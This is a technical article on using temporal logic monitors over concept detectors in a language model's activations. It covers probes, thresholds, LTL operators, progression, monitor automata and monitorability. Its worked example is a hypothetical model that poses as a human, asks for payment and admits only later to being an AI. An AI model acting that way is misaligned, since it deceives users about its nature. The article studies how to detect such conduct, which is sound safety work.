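# Temporal logic monitors over a language model's internal concept detectors

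## Concept detectors, traces and temporal formulas

A temporal logic monitor is a program that checks, step by step, whether a running system obeys a written rule about what may happen and in what order. Engineers have used such monitors to catch faults in ordinary software since at least the early 2000s. They could also apply them to a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. While the model computes each token, a small classifier can read the model's internal state and detect whether a given concept, such as a request for payment, is present. Before the message is complete, a monitor could use the outputs of several classifiers to check a rule like "once the model has posed as a human, it must not ask for money".

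Computer scientists have proved a good deal about what a monitor can conclude from a run that has not ended. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind deployed classifiers over internal states to counter misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. But no published system appears to check full temporal logic over a language model's internal states. The closest systems, *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) and *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025), use Boolean rules, which combine statements with "and", "or" and "not".

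### Reading a concept from activations

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write a language model's computation as a chain of layers. An embedding layer turns the tokens X into a first table of numbers, A₁ = E(X). Each later layer transforms the table before it, Aₗ = Bₗ(Aₗ₋₁), and a readout turns the last table into probabilities for the next token. Every table has one row per token, and that row is a vector of numbers called the token's *activation* at that layer. In current models with seven or eight billion parameters, the vector typically holds 3,000 to 8,000 numbers, according to Rozenfeld and colleagues. The model has to compute these vectors anyway, so a classifier that reads them adds only a small amount of computation.

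A *concept detector* is a function from activations to a score for one named concept. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

sₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the activation for token t, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To find w and b, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model over them, stores the activations, and uses an optimiser to find the values whose scores best match the labels. The language model does not change. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this formula, preceded by a normalisation step, to warn that a model is about to enter a repetition loop.

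A single weighted sum can often pick out a concept as abstract as "poses as a human", because models seem to represent many high-level concepts linearly, as directions in the space of activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) traces this finding through probing work that began in neuroscience, where researchers used linear decoders to study biological neural networks. Other classifiers can replace the weighted sum when a linear boundary is too crude. Beaglehole and colleagues combine nonlinear predictors from every layer and need as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that a linear probe usually needs tens to hundreds of examples, and finds that the variety of conversations in which the concept can occur drives this number up.

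Many existing probes give one score for a whole text. Those of Kramár and colleagues classify the user's prompt by averaging over its tokens, taking a maximum, or using a more complex method. A monitor that checks the order of events needs a score at every token of the model's own output, and De Negri and colleagues require that each score use only information available when the model generates that token. A probe trained on whole texts can produce a score for a single token, but its training doesn't determine what that score means.

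The other common source of detectors is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a short list of active ingredients. It encodes an activation x as a long vector z, then reconstructs an approximation x̂ from z. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) gives the training objective, which the network minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and features often respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of bridges.

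This training needs no labels, so *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) discards features that fire on nearly every sample or on none and treats the rest as candidate detectors, without further supervision. For a safety rule, this saves less work than it seems to, since somebody still has to find the feature that stands for "asks for payment". Helff and colleagues use labelled tokens to find the feature whose average value on tokens with the concept most exceeds its average on the rest. They warn that one feature may respond to several unrelated meanings or capture only a fragment of the concept, so they also allow the detector to be a weighted sum of features or a small decision tree over them. Rozenfeld and colleagues avoid sparse autoencoders because training them takes a lot of compute and they may contain no feature for the concept a policy needs. They instead train a classifier for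 chosen concepts, which seems more natural when the list of concepts is fixed in advance, as it is for most safety rules.

### Thresholds, labels and the trace

Logical formulas are built from *atomic propositions*, statements that are true or false at each step. A threshold τ converts a detector's numerical score, such as 0.73, into an atomic proposition. For example, the proposition p is true at step t when the payment detector's score at t is at least τ.

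Researchers set τ in different ways. Helff and colleagues choose the value that maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive tokens the detector flags and the share of negative tokens it doesn't flag. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, in which false alarms on harmless traffic count most. De Negri and colleagues take the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of healthy responses raise any alarm. This is a stricter requirement, because a long response has many tokens on which a false alarm could occur. The same probe would yield a different proposition p under each method. So p stands for "the payment detector's score reached its threshold", which is close to "the model is asking for payment" only to the extent that the detector is accurate.

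The detectors and their thresholds form a *labelling function*, which takes the raw data of one step and returns the set of atomic propositions true at that step. This construction is not specific to language models. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), Havelund and Roşu monitored Java programs at NASA. Their propositions were predicates on program variables, and code inserted into the program signalled when a predicate's value changed. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) is closer to monitoring activations. It uses an encoder to turn each observation into a vector, and a proposition such as "object not grasped" is true when that vector lies within a distance ε of the vector for at least one example image. The logic operates only on the sets of true propositions, so the field's theorems apply unchanged to activations,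 and all the uncertainty that comes with neural networks is in the labelling function.

A *trace* is the sequence of these sets, one per step. Take three detectors:

- h: the model poses as a human
- p: the model asks for payment
- c: the model says that it is an AI

Real counterparts exist for at least two of them, since the detectors in GAVEL include "masquerade as human" and one for payment tools. Now picture a chat in which the model introduces itself as Anna from customer service, asks for a card payment, and a little later admits to being an AI. Its trace could be

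{}, {h}, {h}, {}, {p}, {}, {c}, {}

with eight steps, of which steps 2 and 3 carry the pose, step 5 the request and step 7 the admission. The empty sets mark steps at which no detector reached its threshold. If the scores for h at the first three steps were 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would give the sets shown, while a threshold of 0.8 would empty the third. Eight tokens are too few for such a conversation, so it may help to think of each step as a phrase; the logic works the same way whatever amount of text a step covers. A set may also hold more than one proposition. Rozenfeld and colleagues found tokens with several active concepts in 54% of the malicious dialogues they detected.

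### The temporal operators

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, adds to Boolean logic a few operators that refer to other steps of the same trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) takes "next" and "until" as basic and derives the other future operators from them. "Eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never occurs. *Past-time LTL* has corresponding operators for earlier steps. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and the last column gives the condition for the formula to hold at step i.

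| Formula | Read as | Holds at step i when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X φ | next | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at i or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ holds at i and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some step k, at i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k |
| Y φ | previous | φ holds at step i − 1 |
| O φ | once | φ holds at i or at some earlier step |
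| H φ | always so far | φ holds at i and at every earlier step |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ holds at some step k, at i or earlier, and φ holds at every step after k up to and including i |

An atomic proposition holds at a step when it belongs to that step's set, and a trace satisfies an LTL formula when the formula holds at step 1. Capital letters denote operators and lowercase letters denote propositions, so H and h are unrelated. "Eventually" and "once" both include the present step.

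Definitions differ at the start and end of a trace. Step 1 has no previous step, so Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, make "previous φ" false there. Havelund and Roşu give it the value of φ at step 1, as if the program's state had been constant before monitoring began, because a monitor may start at any point in a program's run. Standard LTL assumes that traces never end. Manna and Pnueli fit terminating programs to this assumption by repeating a final or dummy state forever, and a language model's output needs some similar convention.

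*Runtime verification* checks one actual trace against such a formula. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property, and defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The verdict can be inconclusive, since a partial trace may not settle whether the property holds. Monitors can work online, while the system runs, or offline, on recordings.

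Model checking, an older technique than runtime verification, examines every execution that a mathematical model of the system allows. It gives far stronger assurance, but it needs a model small enough to explore, and nobody has one for a large language model. Runtime verification needs no model of the system, but it covers fewer executions. Havelund and Roşu acknowledge that their method examines single traces and cannot prove a program correct. If a monitor finds no violation in one conversation, there could still be one in the next.

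*Introduction to Runtime Verification* divides runtime verification into specifying the wanted behaviour, generating a monitor from the specification, and connecting the monitor to the system. For a language model, the specification is a formula over h, p and c, and the labelling function connects the monitor to the model.

### Five rules for one conversation

Here are five formulas over the three detectors.

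- A = G ¬(h ∧ p). At no step does the model pose as a human and ask for payment at once.
- B = G(p → ¬O h). Whenever the model asks for payment, it has not posed as a human at that step or any earlier one.
- C = F c. At some step the model says that it is an AI.
- D = G(h → F c). Every step at which the model poses as a human coincides with, or comes before, a step at which it says it is an AI.
- E = G(h → (c ∨ X c ∨ X X c ∨ X X X c)). Every step at which the model poses as a human has such a statement at the same step or within the next three.

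Formula A forbids only the detection of both concepts at the same time. It has the same form as a classic example in Manna and Pnueli, the mutual exclusion requirement that two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. A model that poses as a person in one sentence and asks for money in the next does not violate the formula.

Formula B closes that gap by ruling out every payment request that comes after a pose. It also rules out everything that A does, because "once" includes the present step. An equivalent forward-looking formula is G(h → G ¬p), which forbids payment requests from any pose onward. B still permits the model to ask for payment first and claim to be human later. But a single pose at the start of a long conversation bars every later request for payment, even after the model has corrected itself.

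Formula C requires at least one admission at any point in the conversation, even if there was nothing to admit, so an honest assistant that never mentions its nature violates it. Formula D requires an admission only after a pose. A single admission can settle any number of earlier poses, but there is no deadline, so the model can keep the user deceived for any length of time before the admission. Formula E adds a three-step deadline, and any trace that satisfies E also satisfies D. Three steps would be far too short if each were a token. A realistic limit might be a hundred tokens, which the same construction can express with a longer formula.

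The five formulas fall into three classes, and a formula's class largely determines how useful a monitor for it can be. A *safety property* is one whose every violation is visible in some finite *prefix*, the part of the trace seen so far. It is traditionally described as the requirement that some bad thing never happens, a description Manna and Pnueli take from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A and B are safety properties, and so is E, where the bad thing is a pose with no admission at that step or any of the next three. A *guarantee property* is one whose every satisfaction is visible in some finite prefix. C is an example, because it is satisfied as soon as the admission occurs. The negation of any safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa.

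D is a *response property*, of the form "every h is eventually followed by c" with no time limit. Manna and Pnueli classify such requirements as "recurrence", meaning that something good must happen infinitely many times. A pose is pending until an admission arrives. An endless trace satisfies D exactly when it contains infinitely many steps at which no pose is pending, because a pose that never received an admission would stay pending forever.

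### What a formula adds to a probe

A single probe with a threshold is much simpler and is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't track the order of events. If a monitor averages the per-token scores for h and for p over a response, or takes the highest of each, the results are the same whether the scores put the pose before the request or after it. When De Negri and colleagues pooled scores by keeping only the highest-scoring token of each response, they lost almost every early warning their probes had given, yet AUROC, the standard measure of how well scores separate two classes, stayed the same. A developer could try to train another probe on the composite concept "asks for payment after posing as a human", since activations do carry information about earlier text. But every new rule would need fresh labelled conversations, and the ordering would be hard to inspect because it would be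 encoded in a few thousand weights.

People can read, dispute and edit a formula. Suppose a company decides that B is too strict and that payment requests are acceptable once the model has admitted to the pose. It can change the rule to G(p → ¬(¬c S h)), which forbids a request only when no admission has come since some earlier pose, and keep the same three detectors. Rozenfeld and colleagues make the same argument for their Boolean rules, comparing them to the detection rules that computer security defenders have long shared in tools such as Snort and YARA and adapted to their own networks.

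Even a simple requirement can produce a formula that is hard to read. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of the doors. Expressing this in LTL takes five nested "until" operators, and the paper calls the result hard to read and even harder to write correctly. To address this, it offers a catalogue of templates, which fit 92% of the 555 specifications that the three collected from at least 35 sources. The table of LTL templates in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* covers most of the earlier example. A and C are its "absence" and "existence" patterns, the forward-looking version of B is "absence after", and D is "response". Someone writing rules for a chatbot could therefore often start from a known template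 and fill in the propositions. The propositions are harder to obtain, since a rule about threats still requires labelled examples and a training run if no threat detector is available.

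## How a formula is checked as each token is generated

The standard methods keep a summary of the trace so far and update it after each token, because rereading the whole trace each time would make the work per token grow with the length of the conversation. The summary is a few stored bits in past-time recursion, a rewritten formula in progression, and the current state in a monitor automaton.

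### Past-time recursion

The value of a past-time formula at one step depends only on the propositions true at that step and on values from the step before. Havelund and Roşu turn this into an algorithm, with rules such as these:

- O φ is true now if φ is true now or O φ was true one step earlier.
- H φ is true now if φ is true now and H φ was true one step earlier.
- φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step earlier.

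Step 1 has no earlier values, so there O φ and H φ both equal φ, and φ S ψ equals ψ.

To check formula B, G(p → ¬O h), the monitor stores one bit, the latest value of O h. At each token it updates the bit from the h detector and then evaluates p → ¬O h. The outer G needs no storage, because the monitor simply raises an alarm whenever the part inside is false. On the example trace this gives:

| Step | True propositions | O h | p → ¬O h |
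| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | false | true |
| 2 | h | true | true |
| 3 | h | true | true |
| 4 | none | true | true |
| 5 | p | true | false |

The alarm comes at step 5, when the model asks for payment and the bit is still on from the pose at step 2. The more lenient rule G(p → ¬(¬c S h)), which allows payment requests after an admission, also needs one bit. That bit turns on at step 2 and off at step 7, when the model says it is an AI. This monitor also raises an alarm at step 5, but unlike B, it would allow a payment request at step 8.

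Havelund and Roşu's software generates such a monitor for any past-time formula. The generated code evaluates the smallest subformulas first and keeps two bits for each, its present and previous values. An optimised version stores only one bit per temporal operator. The time per token is proportional to the length of the formula and doesn't depend on the length of the conversation.

A payment request usually runs over several tokens, and the monitor for B would report a violation at each of them. Havelund and Roşu offer an operator ↑, where ↑p is true only at the step where p becomes true. The rule G(↑p → ¬O h) therefore reports at most one violation per request. However, it misses a pose that begins after the request has started, so it may be better to keep B and group the alarms afterwards.

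The method handles only some LTL formulas. In *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, Roşu proves that the safety properties are exactly those that require some condition on the trace so far to hold at every step. Formula C, F c, is not a safety property, but its negation, G ¬c, is. A monitor can therefore check G ¬c and report that C is satisfied when G ¬c fails, which happens at step 7. This does not work for formula D, G(h → F c), because neither D nor its negation is a safety property.

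Formula E looks forward, but because it is a safety property, it also has a past-time version:

G(Y Y Y h → (c ∨ Y c ∨ Y Y c ∨ Y Y Y c))

If the model posed as a human three steps ago, it must have admitted to being an AI at that step or since. This translation works if Y ("previous") is false at step 1, as in Manna and Pnueli. Under Havelund and Roşu's convention, Y Y Y h ("the model posed as a human three steps ago") equals h at step 1. A conversation that opens with a pose would then set off the alarm immediately, instead of giving the model three steps to admit to being an AI.

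### Progression

*Progression* works directly on future-time formulas. After each step, it rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses progression in TRAC, a system that monitors the text and actions of language model agents. In the rules below, σ is the set of propositions true at the current step, and prg(φ) is the result of rewriting φ with σ.

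| Formula | Becomes |
| --- | --- |
| a, an atomic proposition | true if a is in σ, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬prg(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prg(φ) ∧ prg(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | prg(φ) ∨ prg(ψ) |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | prg(φ) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | prg(φ) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The rules for F, G and U split a formula into a part about the present and a part about the future. For instance, "eventually φ" holds if φ holds now, or if "eventually φ" holds from the next step on.

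Formula D is G(¬h ∨ F c) once the implication is written out. At step 1 the set is empty, so ¬h becomes true and D remains D. At step 2 the set is {h}. Now ¬h becomes false and F c becomes false ∨ F c, so the whole formula becomes

(false ∨ (false ∨ F c)) ∧ D

which simplifies to F c ∧ D. In words, the model still owes an admission, and the original rule continues to apply. Step 3 adds another F c, which is redundant. Steps 4 to 6 change nothing. At step 7 the admission turns F c into true, and the formula is D again. The monitor reports a violation when the formula becomes false and satisfaction when it becomes true. Neither happens to D on this trace, so the verdict stays inconclusive throughout.

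The simplification keeps the formula short. If the monitor removed only the constants "true" and "false", a pose lasting 100 tokens would leave 100 copies of F c. In bad cases, the formula grows exponentially. Amjad and colleagues note that two earlier teams simplified after every step and found formulas manageable in most practical uses, but that some formulas are known to grow exponentially even then.

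Simplification also affects which verdicts the monitor can reach. When c occurs, F c becomes true ∨ F c, and a monitor that checks only for "true" will miss the satisfaction unless it simplifies this formula to "true". Some formulas need more than the rules for "true" and "false". Amjad and colleagues give the example X a ∨ X ¬a, which every trace satisfies, but a monitor with only simple rules detects this one step late.

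The delay can be much longer than one step. Suppose one team requires the model to say at some point that it is an AI, F c, and another team requires it never to say so, G ¬c. No conversation can satisfy both requirements. But progression leaves F c ∧ G ¬c unchanged at every step without c, so a monitor with only simple rules reports no violation until the model says it is an AI. A developer can catch this particular contradiction before deployment, when there is time for a slower and more thorough check.

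Researchers had long treated progression as equivalent to the three-valued semantics of LTL, in which a verdict is true or false only if every possible continuation gives that same verdict. Amjad and colleagues proved the equivalence and checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They first published the result in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) and included it in their longer 2026 paper. Their theorem states that if a finite trace t turns φ into φ′, then t settles φ as true exactly when every trace satisfies φ′, and as false exactly when no trace does. The proof first shows, operator by operator, that a single rewriting step preserves the formula's meaning, and then extends this to traces of any finite length.

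The theorem therefore gives soundness (progression never reaches a verdict that the trace doesn't justify) and completeness (it never misses a verdict that the trace does justify). But completeness assumes that the monitor can recognise every formula that is always true or always false. One way is to translate the remaining formula and its negation into automata and test whether either accepts nothing, which is slow. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* that exact three-valued evaluation requires a PSPACE-complete algorithm, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. They use a polynomial-time evaluation instead, which fails to recognise p ∨ ¬p as true before the first step. They also prove that whenever this faster method gives a definite verdict, the exact method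 agrees.

Progression with a limited simplifier can also raise an alarm late, but the logic never adds a false alarm, because each simplification preserves the formula's meaning. Alamdari and colleagues accept the late alarms and cite an earlier argument that the problematic formulas rarely occur in real specifications.

### Monitor automata

An automaton has a set of states and moves from one to another as each set of propositions arrives. It requires more preparation than progression, but very little work while the model is running. The monitor for E needs only five states:

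| Current state | Next state if c occurs | Next state if c does not occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pose pending | No pose pending | 3 steps left if h occurs, otherwise no pose pending |
| 3 steps left | No pose pending | 2 steps left |
| 2 steps left | No pose pending | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | No pose pending | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

A new pose while another is pending doesn't affect the countdown, because the older pose has the earlier deadline and one admission satisfies the requirement for both. On the example trace, the pose at step 2 starts the countdown. Two steps remain after step 3 and one after step 4, and the monitor reaches "violated" at step 5. The admission at step 7 is two steps too late. With a deadline of 100 tokens instead of three steps, the monitor would have 102 states, and seven bits could store the current one.

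A person can design this monitor by hand, but a program can also build one from any LTL formula φ. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave a construction that produces the smallest possible deterministic monitor:

1. Build two Büchi automata, one for φ and one for ¬φ. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite trace and accepts it if some path through its states visits an accepting state infinitely often. It may have several possible paths, since one state can have several successors for the same input.
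2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept at least one infinite trace.
3. Make each automaton deterministic, by treating every set of states that it could be in at the same time as a single new state.
4. Run the two side by side. If the automaton for φ has no marked state left, nothing that follows can satisfy φ, and the verdict is false. If the automaton for ¬φ has none left, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is inconclusive.
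5. Merge states that give the same verdicts on every continuation.

After the first five sets of the example trace, the automaton for E has no marked state left, so the combined monitor for E outputs "false". A model can break the rule at any later time, so the automaton for ¬E always has a marked state left and the monitor never outputs "true".

Merging states can discard information that people would want. No finite trace settles D, so every state of its monitor gives the verdict "inconclusive", and the procedure merges them all into one. The resulting monitor is useless because its output never changes. Progression also gives the verdict "inconclusive" on D, but its leftover formula F c ∧ D at least shows that an admission is outstanding.

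The Büchi automaton for a formula can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase, so the final monitor for a formula of length n can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that some formulas require a monitor of doubly exponential size, and *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) still gives the same upper bound.

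This can happen after a small change to E, such as G(h → X X X c), which requires an admission exactly three steps after each pose. One admission no longer satisfies the rule for every pending pose, so the monitor has to remember which of the last three steps contained a pose. That takes eight states, plus one for "violated". A delay of exactly 100 tokens would take 2^100 + 1 states, far too many for a table. Past-time recursion can check the same rule with 100 bits, one for each of the last 100 values of h.

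Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential increase by carrying out step 3 during monitoring instead of in advance. Their monitor keeps the set of states that the Büchi automata could currently be in and updates it as the trace arrives. Monitor size seems to be little problem for ordinary rules anyway. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the formulas behind Dwyer and colleagues' specification patterns, and the finished monitors were far smaller than the Büchi automata they came from.

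### Memory, speed and explanations

| | Past-time recursion | Progression | Monitor automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas covered | Past-time conditions that must hold at every step | All of future-time LTL | All of future-time LTL |
| Memory | One bit per temporal operator | The leftover formula, which can grow exponentially | The current state and a transition table, which can be doubly exponential in size |
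| Work per token | Proportional to the formula's length | One rewriting and one simplification | One table lookup |
| Adding a rule | Generate another short program | Add another formula | Build another automaton |
| Evidence after an alarm | The stored bits | The leftover formula and the steps that changed it | The current state |

Roşu notes that any monitor for full LTL that reads the trace once, as it arrives, needs exponential memory for some formulas. Past-time recursion avoids this only because it covers a smaller class of formulas. That limit seems worth accepting for a rule like B, since the monitor needs a single bit and has no simplifier that could delay an alarm.

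Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for language models, although they acknowledge that automata are more common. They argue that progression lets developers add or remove rules without rebuilding an automaton, and that people can read the leftover formula. TRAC also records each step at which the formula changes. For the forward-looking version of B, G(h → G ¬p), step 2 of the example trace adds the obligation G ¬p and step 5 makes the formula false. The record would contain only the two steps that matter, the pose and the payment request. An automaton could keep a similar record of its state changes, but somebody would have to write a readable description of each state.

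Adding rules need not multiply the number of states, because a developer can run a separate automaton for each rule instead of compiling them all into one. Ten rules with five states each need 50 states if they run separately, while a combined automaton could need up to 5^10, or almost ten million. Running them separately also lets the developer see immediately which rule the model broke. However, separate automata can miss conflicts between rules. For example, F c (c eventually holds) and G ¬c (c never holds) can each remain satisfiable on their own even though no continuation satisfies both.

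### Where the check sits in decoding

A language model makes one run through its layers, called a forward pass, for each token. The sampler then picks the next token, and the serving software sends it to the user and feeds it back into the model. So the activation for token t is computed only after the sampler has picked token t, during the forward pass that prepares token t + 1.

A monitor that reads this activation can block token t only if the software holds the token back for one pass. At 100 tokens a second, this would delay the stream by about 10 milliseconds. The monitor could instead read the activation from which the model chooses token t. That activation is available in time, but it could lead to several different tokens, so the detector's score describes what the model may write rather than what it has written.

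If the software sends each token immediately, the monitor can only stop later tokens. In the example, the user would see the token that completes the payment request at step 5, but the software could still cut the message off before a payment link. The better arrangement depends on whether the harm comes from the forbidden words themselves or from what follows them.

Havelund and Roşu describe a similar choice for ordinary programs. Their monitor can run as a separate process, possibly on another computer, and receive events from the program. It can also run inside the program and interrupt it when it breaks a rule, so that the program can recover or change course. But a monitor inside the program slows it down. A monitor that blocks a language model's tokens also slows output, because the software must wait for a verdict before it releases a token.

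Alamdari and colleagues consider three alternatives to stopping: drawing another output from the same model, adding a warning to its prompt, or switching to a safer model. If the software discards a token and samples again, it must also return the monitor to its state before that token. Otherwise a pose that the user never saw would leave the bit for O h on and bar later payment requests. Saving the old state is easy when it is one bit or one state number. The added computation comes mainly from the new forward pass that the monitor needs to obtain the activation for each replacement token.

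Checking the formula itself takes very little time. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) measured an automaton-based LTL monitor at about 0.001 milliseconds per event, regardless of the length of the trace. A model that produces 100 tokens a second spends 10 milliseconds on each token, about 10,000 times as long. The time to build the monitor grew exponentially with the formula's size, but a developer builds it only once, before deployment.

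Evaluating the atomic propositions takes the most computation in Havelund and Roşu's monitors, and here that means running the detectors. A linear probe on an activation of 4,000 numbers takes about 4,000 multiplications, compared with billions for a forward pass through an eight-billion-parameter model. Larger detectors need more computation. To save some of this work, Havelund and Roşu suggest arranging the evaluation so that the monitor checks a proposition only when its value could affect the formula's result. For B, the monitor needs to run only the pose detector until the first pose, both detectors at that token, and only the payment detector from then on.

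## Which properties a partial trace can decide

Progression and monitor automata can both return the verdict "inconclusive", and for some formulas they never return anything else. A developer can identify these formulas before training any detectors, because the verdicts a formula can receive depend only on the formula and on which sets of propositions can occur.

### Three-valued verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart defined the verdicts by looking at everything that could still happen. Let u be the prefix so far, and let uw be the infinite trace that starts with u and continues with w. Their semantics, LTL3, which Leucker restates in the same form, gives the formula φ one of three verdicts on u:

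- true, if uw satisfies φ for every infinite w
- false, if uw satisfies φ for no infinite w
- inconclusive, otherwise

Three detectors give 2³ = 8 possible sets at each step, and w can use them in any order. Two continuations are therefore enough to justify an inconclusive verdict, one that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. After step 4 of the example trace {}, {h}, {h}, {}, {p}, {}, {c}, {}, formula B still holds if no detector ever fires again, and it fails if the next set is {p}. The five formulas receive these verdicts:

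| Formula | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–6 | Steps 7–8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = G ¬(h ∧ p) | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| B = G(p → ¬O h) | inconclusive | false | false |
| C = F c | inconclusive | inconclusive | true |
| D = G(h → F c) | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| E = G(h → (c ∨ X c ∨ X X c ∨ X X X c)) | inconclusive | false | false |

Property A is still undecided because the model could both pose as a human and ask for payment at step 9. Property D is undecided even after the admission at step 7, because the model could pose as a human again and never admit it.

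A verdict of "true" or "false" is final because every continuation of a longer prefix also continues the shorter one. Amjad and colleagues suggest reading "inconclusive" as a missing truth value rather than a third one. Every infinite trace either satisfies or violates D, but an inconclusive prefix doesn't determine which.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A prefix is *good* for a formula if the verdict on it is true, and *bad* if the verdict is false. Either kind is *definitive*. A prefix is *ugly* if neither it nor any finite extension of it is good or bad. Being ugly is a stronger condition than being inconclusive. The first four steps of the example are inconclusive for B but not ugly, because adding {p} produces a bad prefix. After an ugly prefix, the monitor can be switched off, because no further steps can lead to a verdict of true or false.

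Two definitions of *monitorable* build on these terms, and Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, sets them side by side. Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to a given prefix u: some finite extension of u must be good or bad. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart required this of every prefix:

for every finite u there is a finite v such that uv is good or bad.

In other words, the formula has no ugly prefixes. This is the standard sense of the word.

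The formula X c ∨ G F c shows the difference. It requires the model to say that it is an AI either at step 2 or infinitely often. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) points out that a formula of this shape is monitorable relative to every prefix of length one, because a set containing c at step 2 makes it true. In the example trace, however, step 2 is {h}, so the formula is true only if G F c is, and no finite prefix can settle that. The formula is therefore not monitorable in the standard sense.

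Later papers disagree about which definition of monitorability to credit to Pnueli and Zaks. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) credits them with the every-prefix version. Amjad and colleagues note that other authors often credit them with a much weaker version, which requires only that a definitive prefix exist. A claim that a rule is "monitorable in the sense of Pnueli and Zaks" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

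### Rules that no prefix settles

The proof that D is not monitorable takes two continuations. Let u be any prefix, however long.

1. Continue u with {c} at every later step. Every pose in u now comes before an admission or coincides with one, and there are no new poses. D holds.
2. Continue u with {h} at every later step. No admission ever follows these new poses. D fails.

So u is neither good nor bad. Because the argument assumed nothing about u, it also applies to every extension of u, and every prefix is therefore ugly. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument about requests that a system must eventually acknowledge.

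A partial trace also cannot decide G F c, "the model says infinitely often that it is an AI", because continuing the trace with {c} forever satisfies the formula and continuing it with empty sets forever violates it. The same is true of F G ¬h, "from some point on, the model never poses as a human again". Continuing with empty sets forever satisfies it, and continuing with {h} forever violates it.

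A monitor can still confirm that a trace contains at least a given number of admissions. For example, "at least ten steps contain c" is monitorable, and so is "at least a thousand steps contain c". Amjad and colleagues use this family of properties to show that the conjunction of infinitely many monitorable properties can be unmonitorable. Satisfying all of them requires c to occur infinitely often, and that property is not monitorable.

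Even with perfect detector labels and unlimited computing power, D would be inconclusive after every token. The remedy is to change the rule, usually by adding a deadline, as E does.

### Safety, guarantee and their combinations

All safety properties are monitorable, because every prefix u is either definitive or has a definitive extension. If every continuation of u satisfies the safety property φ, then u is good. If some continuation w violates φ, then by the definition of safety the trace uw has a bad finite prefix. That prefix either extends u or lies within u, in which case u is already bad. For a guarantee property, the same argument applies to its negation, with "good" and "bad" swapped. A, B, C and E are therefore all monitorable.

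Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor guarantee properties. One example is F h → F c, which means that if the model ever poses as a human, it also says at some point, before or after, that it is an AI. Adding {c} to any prefix makes it good, so no prefix is ugly and the property is monitorable. A trace whose only detection is one pose violates the formula, but an admission could have followed any of its finite prefixes, so the formula is not a safety property. A trace with no detections satisfies the formula, but a pose and no admission could have followed any of its finite prefixes, so it is not a guarantee property either.

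F h → F c can be written as G ¬h ∨ F c. Havelund and Peled (2023), in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, discuss a formula of this shape and observe that a monitor may never reach a verdict on it, although a verdict always remains possible. On the example trace, the formula becomes true at step 7. As a substitute for D it is much weaker, because a model could satisfy it by saying once at the start that it is an AI and then posing as a human for the rest of the conversation.

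Negating a monitorable property, or joining two with "and" or "or", gives another monitorable property. For "and", if φ and ψ are monitorable, any prefix can be extended until it is definitive for φ. If the extended prefix is bad for φ, it is also bad for φ ∧ ψ. If it is good for φ, it can be extended further until it is definitive for ψ, and the verdict on ψ is then the verdict on φ ∧ ψ. Negation swaps good and bad prefixes, and "or" can be expressed with "and" and "not". So every Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties, which Manna and Pnueli call an *obligation* property, is monitorable.

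### A normal form for safety rules

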